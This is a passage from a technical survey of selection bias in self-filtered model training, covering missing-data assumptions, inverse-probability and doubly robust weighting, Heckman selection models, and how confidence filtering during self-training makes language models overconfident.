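- **P1:** The filter's decision depends only on the question (and unrelated chance), and the model gets the same question in training.
- **P2:** For any given question, the correct answers therefore have the same distribution whether or not the filter keeps the case.
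- **P3:** The labels on the kept cases are correct.
- **P4:** Some setting of the model's parameters gives the right distribution of answers to every question.
- **P5:** The kept cases contain enough information to find that setting.
- **Conclusion:** Training on the kept cases teaches the model to answer all the questions correctly.

P2 follows from P1, and together they mean that the data are missing at random (MAR). The filter's use of x alone supports only that conclusion. P3 fails whenever the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction.

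Under P4, the model is well specified. If it isn't, it can't be right everywhere, and its best fit depends on which cases the filter keeps, even when all the labels are correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question x is always x², and the filter keeps only the questions 0, 1 and 2. A model that can only fit straight lines will fit 2x − 1/3 to these three points, and at x = 5 it predicts about 9.7 instead of 25. If the data included every whole number from 0 to 5, the best line would be 5x − 10/3, which gives about 21.7 at the same point.

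A more flexible model can represent x² exactly, but it may then violate P5. Both x² and x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fit the three kept points perfectly, but they give 25 and 85 at x = 5. The model's answer there therefore depends on how its architecture and training procedure make it extrapolate.

Large neural networks are flexible, which makes P4 more plausible and P5 harder to satisfy. P5 is most likely to hold when the kept cases include every kind of question the model will be asked, and positivity provides this overlap. Without it, a model might still correctly apply what it learned from easy questions to hard ones, but MAR does not guarantee this.

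### Weighting the kept cases

If the filter keeps some cases of every kind, developers can correct the mix by giving more weight to the kinds it usually discards. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. Let π(x) = P(s = 1 | x) be the chance that the filter keeps a question, and let ℓ be the model's loss on it, a measure of its error against the correct answer. Under MAR, the weighted average over the kept cases has the right expected value:

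E[s × ℓ / π(x)] = E[P(s = 1 | x, y*) × ℓ / π(x)] = E[π(x) × ℓ / π(x)] = E[ℓ]

The second equality uses MAR to replace P(s = 1 | x, y*) with π(x), which then cancels. A case that had a one-third chance of passing the filter counts three times, once for itself and twice for similar cases the filter discarded.

The same method can estimate a model's accuracy. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the model is right 67.5% of the time. Suppose a filter keeps all the easy questions, half of the middling ones and a tenth of the hard ones, and a person then checks the kept answers.

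| Group | In the pool | Chance of passing | Kept | Right among kept | Weight | Weighted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 1 | 500 | 475 | 1 | 475 |
| Middling | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Hard | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Without weights, the model appears to be right on 567 of 670 questions, or 84.6%. Weighting changes the estimate to 675 out of 1,000, or 67.5%, which matches the true accuracy.

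Large weights make the estimate unstable. If two more of the 20 hard answers happened to be right, the estimate would rise by 2 percentage points. If the filter kept only 1% of the hard questions, about two would remain, each with a weight of 100, and a single right answer would add 10 points.

With a strict threshold of 0.9, the chance of passing is 0 for the middling and hard groups. Their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and no kept case could represent them anyway. Developers would have to keep some low-scoring cases at random to restore positivity.

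Weighting can't correct false labels either. The example works because a person checked the kept answers. If a program counted every pseudo-label as right, the estimated accuracy would be 100% whatever the weights. In training, a large weight on a hard question also multiplies the effect of a wrong pseudo-label.

### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to predict the missing results with a model. A doubly robust estimator combines such predictions with weighting, and it gives the right expected value if either the predictions or the weights are correct. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, use an estimator of this form to work out how common each class is. For accuracy, the equivalent is

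(1/N) Σ [m(x) + (s / π(x)) × (v − m(x))]

where N is the number of questions in the pool, m(x) is the predicted chance that the model's answer is right, and v is 1 if a check finds it right and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts with a prediction for every question, including the discarded ones. It then uses the kept cases to measure how far off the predictions are, and weights these corrections.

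The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. For a given kind of question, let π₀ be the true chance of passing and π the estimated chance, and let μ be the true accuracy and m the predicted accuracy. The expected value of the estimate is m + (π₀/π) × (μ − m). If the weights are correct, π₀/π is 1 and the expected value is μ. If the predictions are correct, μ − m is 0 and the expected value is again μ, whatever the weights.

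In the pool of 1,000, suppose the predictions are the model's own confidence scores of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.50 for the easy, middling and hard groups. These scores predict 810 right answers, or 81.0%, which is far too high. Among the kept cases, they overstate the number of right answers by 10 in the easy group, 22.5 in the middling group and 8 in the hard group. After weighting, these overstatements are 10, 45 and 80, for a total of 135. Subtracting 135 from 810 leaves 675, so the estimate is again 67.5%. The protection disappears if the predictions and the weights are both wrong. With the same confidence scores and a weight of 1 for every kept case, the estimate is about 77%.

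This method also fails at a strict threshold of 0.9. The checked answers can correct the confidence scores only in the easy group, so the estimate falls from 81.0% to 80.0%. The scores for the discarded questions, where the model is most overconfident, remain uncorrected.

### Labels that depend on the class

Researchers have tested these corrections mainly on image classification, where people choose which images to label. Classes that people prefer to label get more labels, so the labels are called informative. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*, give the example that people are more willing to tag a Chihuahua than a leatherback turtle.

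A confidence filter can worsen an imbalance in the labelled data. Hu and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 50 labelled images in the most popular class and only one in the rarest, although the full dataset was balanced. The model's average confidence was above 0.95 for popular classes and below 0.05 for rare ones, so with a fixed threshold of 0.95 it added pseudo-labels mostly to classes that already had many labels. Overall accuracy was 65.6%.

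Reweighting the labelled images by class raised accuracy to 89.5%, and lowering the threshold for rare classes raised it to 88.2%. A doubly robust combination of the two reached 93.8%. With twice the imbalance, however, adding the two corrections did slightly better than the doubly robust version, at 94.1% compared with 94.0%.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Semi-supervised Learning with Non-random Missing Labels*, found false labels as well as missing ones. In a similar experiment, most of the images that FixMatch confidently assigned to popular classes belonged to other classes, while images it tentatively assigned to rare classes fell below the confidence threshold. Many of the errors were between similar classes, such as cars and trucks.

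Their method records how the predicted class of each image changes during training. It uses this history to adjust new pseudo-labels, favoring classes that the model often confuses with its current prediction and classes with few pseudo-labels. With 20 labelled images in the most common class and one in the rarest, the method reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the method of Hu and colleagues and 56.3% for plain FixMatch. With 50 in the most common class, the two corrected methods were almost equally accurate.

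Sportisse and colleagues criticised the weights used by Hu and colleagues for depending on how common a class is rather than on how likely its members are to have a label. Their experiment used 10,015 images of skin conditions, 71% of which show harmless moles. They gave each of the seven conditions 70 labels, so the most common class had the smallest share of its images labelled. Ordinary pseudo-labelling reached 57.7% accuracy, while the method of Hu and colleagues reached 49.4%. Estimating each class's chance of having a label and weighting by its inverse gave about 66%.

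Later results suggest that doubly robust estimation is better for measuring class imbalance than for training. Pham and colleagues compared three estimates of the class shares from the same trained model on a 127-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Averaging the model's predictions misallocated 29.1% of the images, inverse-probability weighting 22.4%, and the doubly robust estimator 3.7%. On CIFAR-100, where each class had few labels, the doubly robust estimator had no clear advantage.

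Pham and colleagues used a doubly robust loss to train the classifier itself on CIFAR-10, in a setting where the classes with the fewest labels were the most common among unlabelled images. Accuracy fell to 67.1%, compared with 83.3% for their own method, which estimates the class shares first and then trains without inverse weights. They attribute the difference to very small labelling probabilities, which made training unstable.

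All of these methods start with some true labels, including at least one for every class. A self-filtering pipeline for a language model may have no true labels and no kept cases for some kinds of question, so the same corrections would probably improve it less.

### What the kept data can't reveal

Different explanations for missing data can fit the observed data equally well. Suppose a model answers 100 similar questions, and 40 of the answers are missing from a dataset. Of the 60 it contains, 48 are right and 12 are wrong.

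| | If the data are MAR | If the data are MNAR |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in total | 80 | 60 |
| Chance of keeping a right answer | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of keeping a wrong answer | 60% | 30% |
| Expected right answers kept | 48 | 48 |
| Expected wrong answers kept | 12 | 12 |

Both explanations predict exactly what the dataset contains, but the model's accuracy is 80% under one and 60% under the other. Collecting more data with the same filter wouldn't help tell them apart, because both would still predict the same proportions.

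Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that this problem is general. They take any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data and split it into three parts: the probability of each pattern of missing values, the distribution of the observed values within each pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given everything observed.

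The data provide no direct evidence about the last part, which comes entirely from the model's assumptions. The proof replaces it with a distribution that doesn't depend on the pattern, which makes the model MAR. The fit to the observed data doesn't change, because the probabilities of all possible missing values add up to 1 under either distribution.

A statistical test can therefore provide evidence of MNAR only by assuming something about how the data went missing. Sportisse and colleagues' test for informative labels assumes that the chance of having a label depends only on the class. It compares a model in which that chance is equal for all classes with one in which it varies by class, and rejects MCAR if the second model fits much better.

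On the skin images, the test gave an average p-value of 0.68 over ten runs when the labels were MCAR, so it found no evidence against MCAR. With informative labels, the p-value was below 0.0001 in every run. But the test doesn't distinguish MNAR from MAR. For example, if doctors skipped blurry images and one condition's images were blurrier than the rest, the labels would be MAR, and the test could reject MCAR.

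Developers who build a filter are in a better position than the theorem suggests, because they can check its code to see what the selection depends on. They also have the discarded questions and can pay experts to answer some of them. Someone who downloads a filtered dataset may have neither the code nor the discarded questions, and would then need outside information to tell whether the missing cases can be ignored.

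## Heckman's selection model applied to a confidence filter

If the kept cases differ from the discarded ones in ways that no recorded feature captures, weighting can't correct the difference. Analysts then need a model of how selection and outcome are linked. The economist James Heckman developed the standard one in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages. Researchers know the wages only of people who have jobs, and those people may be able to earn more than others with the same education and experience. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), Heckman applied the method to women's labor supply.

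### Two equations with linked errors

The model has one equation for selection and one for the outcome:

s = 1 if g(w) + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

y = f(x) + ε, recorded only if s = 1

In the wage example, s shows whether a person has a job and y is the wage. The features w affect selection and the features x affect the outcome. The errors u and ε stand for everything else that affects selection and the outcome, respectively. The model assumes they are jointly normal with means of 0. The variance of u is 1, the standard deviation of ε is σ, and the correlation between the two errors is ρ.

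If ρ is 0, the outcomes are missing at random (MAR) given the recorded features. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded factors that make selection more likely also tend to raise the outcome.

Because the errors are normal, ε equals ρσu plus a part unrelated to u. A case enters the kept data when u is above −g(w), so the average of ε among kept cases is ρσ times the average of u above that point. This average is λ(g) = φ(g)/Φ(g), where φ(g) is the height of the standard bell curve at g and Φ(g) is the share of such cases that pass. Therefore

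E[y | x, w, s = 1] = f(x) + ρσλ(g(w))

Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It grows as selection becomes stricter, as these values for ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1 show:

| Share kept | λ | Bias in the average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 |

The bias is largest for the kinds of case that rarely pass the filter. Inverse-probability weighting gives those kinds more weight but doesn't change the average outcome among their kept members, so it can increase the overall bias.

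The "specification error" in Heckman's title means that a regression has the wrong form. An ordinary regression on the kept cases leaves out λ. Since λ varies with the features, their estimated coefficients include part of λ's effect.

### Estimating the correction

The first step of Heckman's two-step method fits a probit regression to every case, kept or discarded. This regression uses the features to model the chance that a case is kept as Φ(g(w)), and it gives a value of λ for each case. The second step fits an ordinary regression of y on x and λ, using only the kept cases. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. To predict outcomes for the whole pool, the analyst uses f(x) without the λ term. The method needs the features of the discarded cases but not their outcomes.

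The alternative is to fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. With e = (y − f(x))/σ, each case contributes one of these terms to the log-likelihood:

- Discarded: log Φ(−g)
- Kept: log(φ(e)/σ) + log Φ((g + ρe)/√(1 − ρ²))

The last term is the log of the chance that a case with that outcome would pass. If ρ is 0, it becomes log Φ(g), and selection no longer affects the fit of the outcome equation.

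Toomet and Henningsen note in *Sample Selection Models in R* that in 1976 the two-step solution cost $15 of computing and the maximum-likelihood solution cost $700. Cost no longer matters, and they generally prefer maximum likelihood because it is more precise. But maximum likelihood can fail to converge when the correlation ρ is close to 1 or −1. In one of their examples, where the true correlation was 1, the two-step method still gave an answer, although its estimate of 1.15 is impossible for a correlation.

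### A confidence filter in Heckman's terms

In self-filtering, the confidence score minus the threshold corresponds to g + u, and the outcome is whether the model's answer is right. The features might be a question's topic, length and number of steps. A positive ρ means that, among questions with the same features, answers with higher scores are right more often. The kept answers are then right more often than average for their features. Any useful confidence score should produce this pattern, and therefore this bias.

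Because an answer is either right or wrong, the outcome equation also becomes a probit: y is 1 if f(x) + ε > 0, with σ set to 1. Accuracy among the kept answers is

P(y = 1 | x, s = 1) = Φ₂(f, g; ρ) / Φ(g)

where Φ₂ is the probability that the answer is right and also passes the filter. Suppose a model gets half of its geometry problems right, the filter keeps half of them, and ρ is 0.5. Accuracy is then 67% among the kept answers and 33% among the discarded ones. Someone who judged the model's geometry by the kept answers would overestimate it by 17 percentage points.

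The error correlation ρ is 0 if the outcome is the correct answer itself, because a confidence filter leaves that answer missing at random (MAR) given the full question. It can still be positive if the outcome is whether a sampled answer is right, because the sampling randomness that produces a right answer can also raise its confidence score.

Like weighting, Heckman's method needs true outcomes for the kept cases, so someone would first have to check a sample of the kept answers.

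### When the designer already knows the rule

Heckman's first step estimates the selection rule. The designer of a confidence filter wrote the rule, so this step is unnecessary if the designer has stored the scores. But knowing the rule isn't enough to determine ρ, which depends on how well the score predicts correctness among questions with the same features.

If the scores are stored, an analyst can estimate this relationship more directly. The analyst predicts the score from the features, using every question in the pool, and takes u as the actual score minus the predicted score. For a continuous outcome, the expected value given the score is then f(x) + ρσu, so the regression can use u in place of λ. With a strict threshold, however, nearly all the checked answers have high values of u, so the estimate for the whole pool still depends on extending the fitted line below the threshold.

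The λ correction is more useful to someone who has the discarded questions but not their scores. Developers can also have experts check some of the discarded answers, whereas nobody can look up the wage of a person without a job.

### Thresholds with no random part

If x is the full question and the score is a fixed function of the question, such as the probability of the model's most likely answer, then x determines the score. The error u is therefore constant, so ρ, its correlation with ε, is undefined and cannot be estimated from any amount of data.

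In this situation there is no selection bias of Heckman's kind. The problem is a lack of positivity, which λ can't solve.

Heckman's model fits better when the score has a random part, as with agreement among sampled answers, or when x contains less information than the filter used. An analyst who records only topic and length leaves much of the score unexplained, so ρ is meaningful again. But leaving out features adds no information about the discarded questions. Unless something else changes which questions are selected, the estimate of ρ depends on the assumed error distribution.

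### Errors that aren't normal

Confidence scores often don't have normal errors. For example, if the score is the share of eight attempts that give the most common answer, it can take at most eight values, and many easy questions score exactly 1.

Wrongly assuming normal errors can cause serious problems. Toomet and Henningsen simulated data with skewed errors from a related model with two outcome equations, then fitted the model as if the errors were normal. One intercept was estimated at −0.71 although its true value was 0, and the procedure often failed to converge. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, found that maximum likelihood can falsely indicate severe selection bias when errors are non-normal.

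Researchers have relaxed the assumption of normal errors in several ways. *Symmetric generalized Heckman models* (2022) replaces the normal distribution with a wider family of symmetric ones, including Student's t, which allows more extreme values, but this doesn't help with skewed errors. O'Neill's more flexible version combines decision trees with an error distribution that adapts to the data.

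The bias itself doesn't depend on normality. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive a formula that holds for any distribution. If R is the outcome minus the prediction, then among cases with similar scores

E[R | s = 1] = E[R] + Cov(R, s) / P(s = 1)

In Heckman's model, where R is ε and the comparison is between cases with the same features, the covariance is ρσφ(g). Dividing it by Φ(g) gives ρσλ(g). The normality assumption is needed only to calculate the covariance when the discarded outcomes are unknown.

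Somani and colleagues could measure the selection bias directly because they had relevance labels for both the ads their system filtered out and the ads it kept. The model's scores had an ECE of 1.6% to 1.9% before other rules filtered the ads, and 7.8% to 8.1% afterward. The remaining ads were less relevant than their scores implied, by 7.3 percentage points in one region and 7.8 in the other. Almost all of this gap came from selection among ads with similar scores.

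This bias has the opposite sign from the one in the geometry example, so ρ isn't guaranteed to be positive when the filter uses rules other than the confidence threshold. A threshold on a calibrated score alone doesn't cause this problem.

### Instruments

Heckman's model is much more reliable with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a case passes but not its outcome. The assumption that the instrument does not affect the outcome is called an exclusion restriction. In the wage example, researchers often use the presence of children, assuming this affects whether a woman works but not the wage an employer would offer.

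Without an instrument, the same features determine both f and λ, so the two are hard to separate in the regression. This is worse because λ is nearly linear in g over much of its range. When g rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the share kept rises from 31% to 69% and λ falls from 1.14 to 0.51. A straight line between those points would give 0.83 at g = 0, and the correction depends on the small difference between that and the true value of 0.80.

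Toomet and Henningsen show the effect in simulations with 500 cases, where the true ρ is −0.7 and the true slope of the outcome equation is 1. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Simulation | Estimated ρ | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| With an instrument | −0.54 (0.15) | 0.73 (0.16) |
| Without one | −0.13 (0.73) | 1.40 (0.45) |
| Without one, wider range of x | −0.77 (0.09) | 0.95 (0.05) |

The last simulation gives good estimates because some cases almost always pass. For these cases λ is close to 0, so the kept outcomes show f directly, and the assumption that f is linear extends it to the other cases. A question pool may also contain kinds of question that nearly always pass, but they help less with a neural network, because a flexible f can follow one pattern on easy questions and a different one on hard ones.

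Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, reviewed simulation studies of the two-step method and advised checking how closely λ follows the other features before choosing an estimator. Maximum likelihood is preferable if λ follows them only loosely. If it follows them very closely, an ordinary regression on the kept cases is more robust than Heckman's correction, even though the regression ignores the selection. Economists also cite a 1992 review by Winship and Mare for the model's fragility without an instrument.

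### Random thresholds as an instrument

A self-filtering pipeline has no obvious natural instrument. A question's length affects both the score and the chance of a right answer. The number of attempts affects whether a question passes the filter, but it can also change the pseudo-label if that label comes from a majority vote.

Rewording the request for stated confidence is a better candidate. If the model has already answered, the wording can change the score without changing whether the answer is right. It would be a weak instrument, though, because only 4% to 9% of answers crossed the threshold in the rewording test by Meyer and colleagues.

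Developers can create a stronger instrument by drawing each question's threshold at random. The draw affects whether the answer passes but has no connection to whether it is right. Courts create similar variation when they assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge may grant bail to a defendant whom a strict judge would detain, which reveals whether that defendant returns to court without committing another crime.

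Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what such variation can reveal without assuming normal errors. If Z is the decision-maker and D is 1 when the outcome is recorded, their formula for the chance of a positive outcome Y among cases with features X is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

Suppose half of the questions in the earlier pool of 1,000, where the model is right 67.5% of the time, get a threshold of 0.9 and the other half get 0.7. Scaled up to the whole pool, the 0.9 threshold keeps 500 answers, of which 475 are right, and the 0.7 threshold keeps 800, of which 655 are right. The formula divides the 180 extra right answers by the 300 extra kept answers, which gives 60%.

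The formula gives the accuracy of the answers with middling scores, not of the whole pool. It gives the pool's accuracy only if the unrecorded factors that make a case sensitive to the choice of decision-maker are unrelated to the case's outcome. A confidence threshold breaks this condition by design, because lowering the threshold admits answers with middling scores.

Chen, Li and Mao consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for many applications, and also derive bounds. Here, the 200 hard questions never pass either threshold, so the data show only that between 655 and 855 answers are right, an accuracy of 65.5% to 85.5%.

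The probit version of Heckman's model gives a single estimate of overall accuracy. With no features, its two unknowns are overall accuracy and ρ, and it can match the accuracies of 95% and 60% in the two groups that pass the filter. The fitted ρ is about 0.84, which implies an accuracy of about 14% on the hard questions and 68.4% overall. These are close to the true values of 10% and 67.5%. But the estimates would be the same if every answer to a hard question were correct, because the fit uses none of those answers.

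Setting the threshold to 0 for some randomly chosen questions restores positivity, so inverse-probability weighting works and Heckman's model is unnecessary. This amounts to auditing a random sample of the answers that would otherwise be discarded.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that learn only from the actions they carry out. If every action below a cutoff has zero chance of selection, choosing more randomly among those above it still gives the system no outcomes for those below. The system needs a separate sample of rejected actions, taken at a rate that doesn't depend on its own scores.

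### Howe's experiments with neural networks

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether Heckman's correction can repair the uncertainty estimates of neural networks. Each network learned to predict y from a single input x, using data from a known formula:

y = sin(1.5x) + 0.5x + ε

The input x was spread evenly between −3 and 3, and σ was 0.5. Selection kept half of the cases overall, but the chance of passing fell from about 95% at low x to about 5% at high x. In half of the set-ups, a random variable z also affected selection and served as the instrument. Each run began with 2,000 cases, and Howe repeated each set-up eight times.

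The test checked whether 90% prediction intervals contained 90% of new outcomes where at most 30% of cases had passed. With ρ = 0, ordinary methods did well. At ρ = 0.9, with the instrument affecting selection, the intervals from an ensemble of five uncorrected networks contained only 64.4% of those outcomes. Developers often use disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of uncertainty, but here it did not reveal the bias because all five networks had learned the same biased average.

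Inverse-probability weighting raised the average bias from 0.441 to 0.678, with coverage of 43.1%, even though Howe gave it the exact selection probabilities. It put the most weight on cases that had passed the filter despite a low probability of selection, and these had the most inflated outcomes. Heckman's two-step correction reduced the average bias to 0.002 and brought coverage to 88.9%.

| Coverage of 90% intervals at ρ = 0.9 | With instrument | Without instrument |
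|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ensemble | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Joint maximum likelihood | 89.1% | 84.7% |

The 84.7% in the last row is misleading. Without the instrument, maximum likelihood estimated ρ at 0.14, and its predictions were still off by 0.582 on average. Its intervals contained most outcomes only because they were very wide.

The instrument also reduced bias in the uncorrected ensemble. It accounted for half of the random variation in selection, which lowered the correlation between that variation and ε from 0.9 to about 0.64. When a fifth of cases pass, Heckman's formula gives an uncorrected bias of 0.63 without the instrument and 0.45 with it. Random thresholds would have the same effect on a confidence filter, but the filter would keep more wrong answers and discard more right ones.

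When Howe fitted both equations together from the start using flexible networks, the outcome network absorbed the correction and the estimate of ρ fell towards 0. Howe solved this by fixing ρ at 0 for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data. The two-step method didn't need such a schedule, so Howe recommends it as the default.

The correction had an advantage in these simulations because the errors were normal and the instrument was valid. Howe's tests on California house prices and wine quality ratings were harder, since the real data didn't follow the assumed distribution. Howe removed outcomes by a known rule with ρ = 0.8 and an instrument. In regions where few cases passed, the two-step method's intervals had a calibration error of 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine. The uncorrected ensemble's errors were 0.201 and 0.223, and weighting gave 0.235 and 0.252. Networks trained on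 the complete data had the lowest errors, 0.026 and 0.049.

Howe also fitted the model to published AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and there is no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ went to 1 or −1, the limits of its range, which suggests that the data could not determine it.

### Heckman's model in machine learning

Other machine-learning researchers have used Heckman's model mainly for prediction from tabular data. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) combines the two-step method with limits on how much predictions may differ between groups. Its example is a model that predicts college achievement from the records of admitted students. Such a model can satisfy a fairness rule among those students but break it among all applicants.

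Choosing the exclusion restriction is often the hardest part of using Heckman's model. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, automated this choice with a program that searches for features to leave out of the outcome equation without trying every combination. The program looks for a good fit to the kept cases and an estimate of ρ within a range the user considers plausible. But a good fit doesn't prove that an omitted feature has no effect on the outcome. A randomly drawn confidence threshold has no such effect by construction.

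Recent work in econometrics combines selection models with flexible machine learning. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) covers data that have passed through several selection rules, where unrecorded factors affect both selection and outcome. Many training pipelines fit this description because they filter by length or format as well as by confidence. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) adds sensitivity analysis, which examines how much the results would change if the assumptions were wrong.

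No published study appears to have applied Heckman's correction to a language model's self-filtered training data. Howe's experiments didn't involve language models. The closest work is by Hu and Tang, whose loops kept a rewritten instruction if it scored higher on a small test set. Their model of this process also assumes normal errors and includes the inverse Mills ratio, λ. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by an amount d, and the measured difference has normal noise with standard deviation d. The measurement is right on average, but when the loop accepts the rewrite, the measurement overstates the rewrite's relative performance by an expected λ(−1) × d, or about 1.53d.

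Hu and Tang compared the selection model's predictions with 72 rewrites that their loops accepted in the first round. With 16 test items, the measured gains overstated the true ones by 9.1 percentage points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average overstatement was 3.2 points and the model predicted 3.8. The model fitted individual settings less well. On a set of banking questions with 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the actual figure was 12.9. A normal selection model can therefore describe average selection effects in language models fairly well, at least when selection uses test scores and a separate pilot run supplies some of the model's parameters.

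## What self-filtering does to calibration

Self-filtering can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. The overconfidence must come from the filter or other choices in the pipeline, not just from the model learning from its own answers. In the simplest kind of self-training, which has no filter, the expected change to the model is zero.

### The zero-gradient argument

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters in the direction that makes the training answers more probable. This direction is the gradient of log p(y | x), where y is the training answer to question x. Sumit and colleagues point out that if y is an exact sample from the model's current distribution, the gradient (∇) is zero on average:

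E[∇ log p(y | x)] = Σ p(y | x) × ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sum covers all possible answers. Their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

In the earlier example, the model answers 108 seven times out of eight and 96 once. Training on 108 raises the logit of 108 in proportion to 1 − 7/8 = 1/8, and training on 96 lowers it in proportion to 7/8. The increases are seven times as common as the decreases but a seventh of the size, so the two cancel out.

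They cancel only on average. One set of samples might contain too many 96s, which would move the model slightly towards that answer, but nothing systematically pushes it towards higher confidence.

An input-level filter preserves this result. If s(x) is 1 for a kept question and 0 for a discarded one, then

E[s(x) × ∇ log p(y | x)] = E[s(x) × 0] = 0

Filtering by agreement can skew the training data if the pipeline trains on the same answers it used to filter. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the pipeline keeps the question only if at least six of eight attempts agree. If it then trains on those eight attempts, the first answer makes up 81% of the training answers on average, because the sets that pass the filter mostly favor that answer. Drawing new samples for training would keep the average at 70%.

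If the expected update is zero, the model learns nothing on average. Accuracy improved in the PaLM experiment only because the majority vote kept the updates from canceling out. The resulting nonzero average update can also raise the model's confidence.

### Choices that break the cancellation

A response-level filter breaks the cancellation directly. Let s(y) be 1 if the filter keeps answer y, and treat the filter as fixed during the update. Then

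E[s(y) × ∇ log p(y | x)] = Σ s(y) × ∇p(y | x) = ∇P(s = 1 | x)

Training therefore raises the probability that the model's answers pass the filter. That probability is the model's accuracy when the filter checks correctness, but a confidence filter passes any high-scoring answer, right or wrong. In the example, discarding the 96s removes every update that would lower the logit of 108.

Greedy answering has a similar effect. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it trains on 108 every time instead of seven times out of eight.

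Many pipelines use top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of p. With p set to 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.96 is the only option left. The model then trains on that token every time, although it gave other tokens a 4% probability. Sampling at a low temperature also favors likely answers. A temperature of 0.7, which the PaLM experiment used, would change the probabilities of two options from 87.5% and 12.5% to 94% and 6%.

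Repeated passes over the same answers are a less obvious cause of overconfidence. After the first pass, the parameters have moved towards the sampled answer, so it is no longer a random sample from the current model. In the extreme case, the model memorizes the one answer it sampled. It would end up certain of 108 in seven out of eight training runs and certain of 96 in the other. The average over all runs would still be correct, but every individual model would be overconfident.

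### Hard labels and the kept errors

In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the filter keeps 500 easy ones, including 25 with wrong answers. With hard labels, the training loss for each question is −log p(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the model's own answer. The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula, so the loss treats the 25 wrong answers the same way as the 475 correct ones. It is lowest when the model gives all 500 answers a probability of 1.

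The table shows the average loss in the easy group at different levels of confidence. It assumes two possible answers to each question.

| Confidence | Loss against pseudo-labels | Loss against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.204 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.346 |

Training on the correct answers would move the model's confidence towards 0.95, which matches the group's accuracy, but training on the pseudo-labels pushes it towards 1. As confidence rises, the training loss falls towards zero while overconfidence grows from 2 points to 5.

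Calibrating the scores before filtering doesn't prevent this. Even if the filter correctly gives an answer a 95% chance of being right, the hard label replaces 95% with 100%. A soft label that copies the model's current probabilities avoids the problem because its gradient is zero, as in the zero-gradient argument, but for the same reason it doesn't correct the 25 errors either.

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. Its remedy for image classifiers combines soft labels with mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images and their labels. To ensure that some of the feedback is correct, it also includes a minimum number of images with true labels in every training batch, which a language-model pipeline without true labels can't do.

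### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues studied these effects in Qwen3-1.7B. In each round of the standard version, which had no filter, the model gave one short answer to each of 3,000 factual questions, using top-p sampling with p = 0.95. It then trained on all 3,000 answers twice, and the resulting model answered the same questions in the next round. After five rounds, the researchers tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the training pool. They repeated the main versions with three random seeds.

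The original model was already so overconfident that raw ECE rose by only 0.015. The researchers therefore used a more sensitive measure, which they call calibration drift. They fitted a temperature to the original model on half of the test questions and applied it to the final model. The drift is the final model's average confidence minus its accuracy on the other half.

The drift was +0.049, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, and the fall in AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704 was within the noise.

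AUROC stayed nearly constant, but in the fifth of the test questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% (about 104 of 120 correct) to 80.0% (96 of 120). If the same happened in the training pool, each new round of self-filtering would add more errors to the training set.

To find the cause, Sumit and colleagues measured entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, which is 0 when one token has a probability of 1. On the training answers, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. Top-p sampling reinforced the decline. At the start, the most likely token already had a probability of at least 95% at 73% of steps, so the sampler could pick only that token. After five rounds, the share of such steps had risen to 90%.

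The table compares versions of the loop. A value of 1 in the second column means entropy stayed the same from round to round.

| Version | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift | Final AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.795 | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| Exact sampling* | 0.856 | +0.026 | 0.705 |
| One pass | 0.944 | −0.017 | 0.727 |
| One pass and exact sampling* | 1.003 | −0.073 | 0.703 |
| Random half of the answers | 0.881 | −0.003 | 0.721 |
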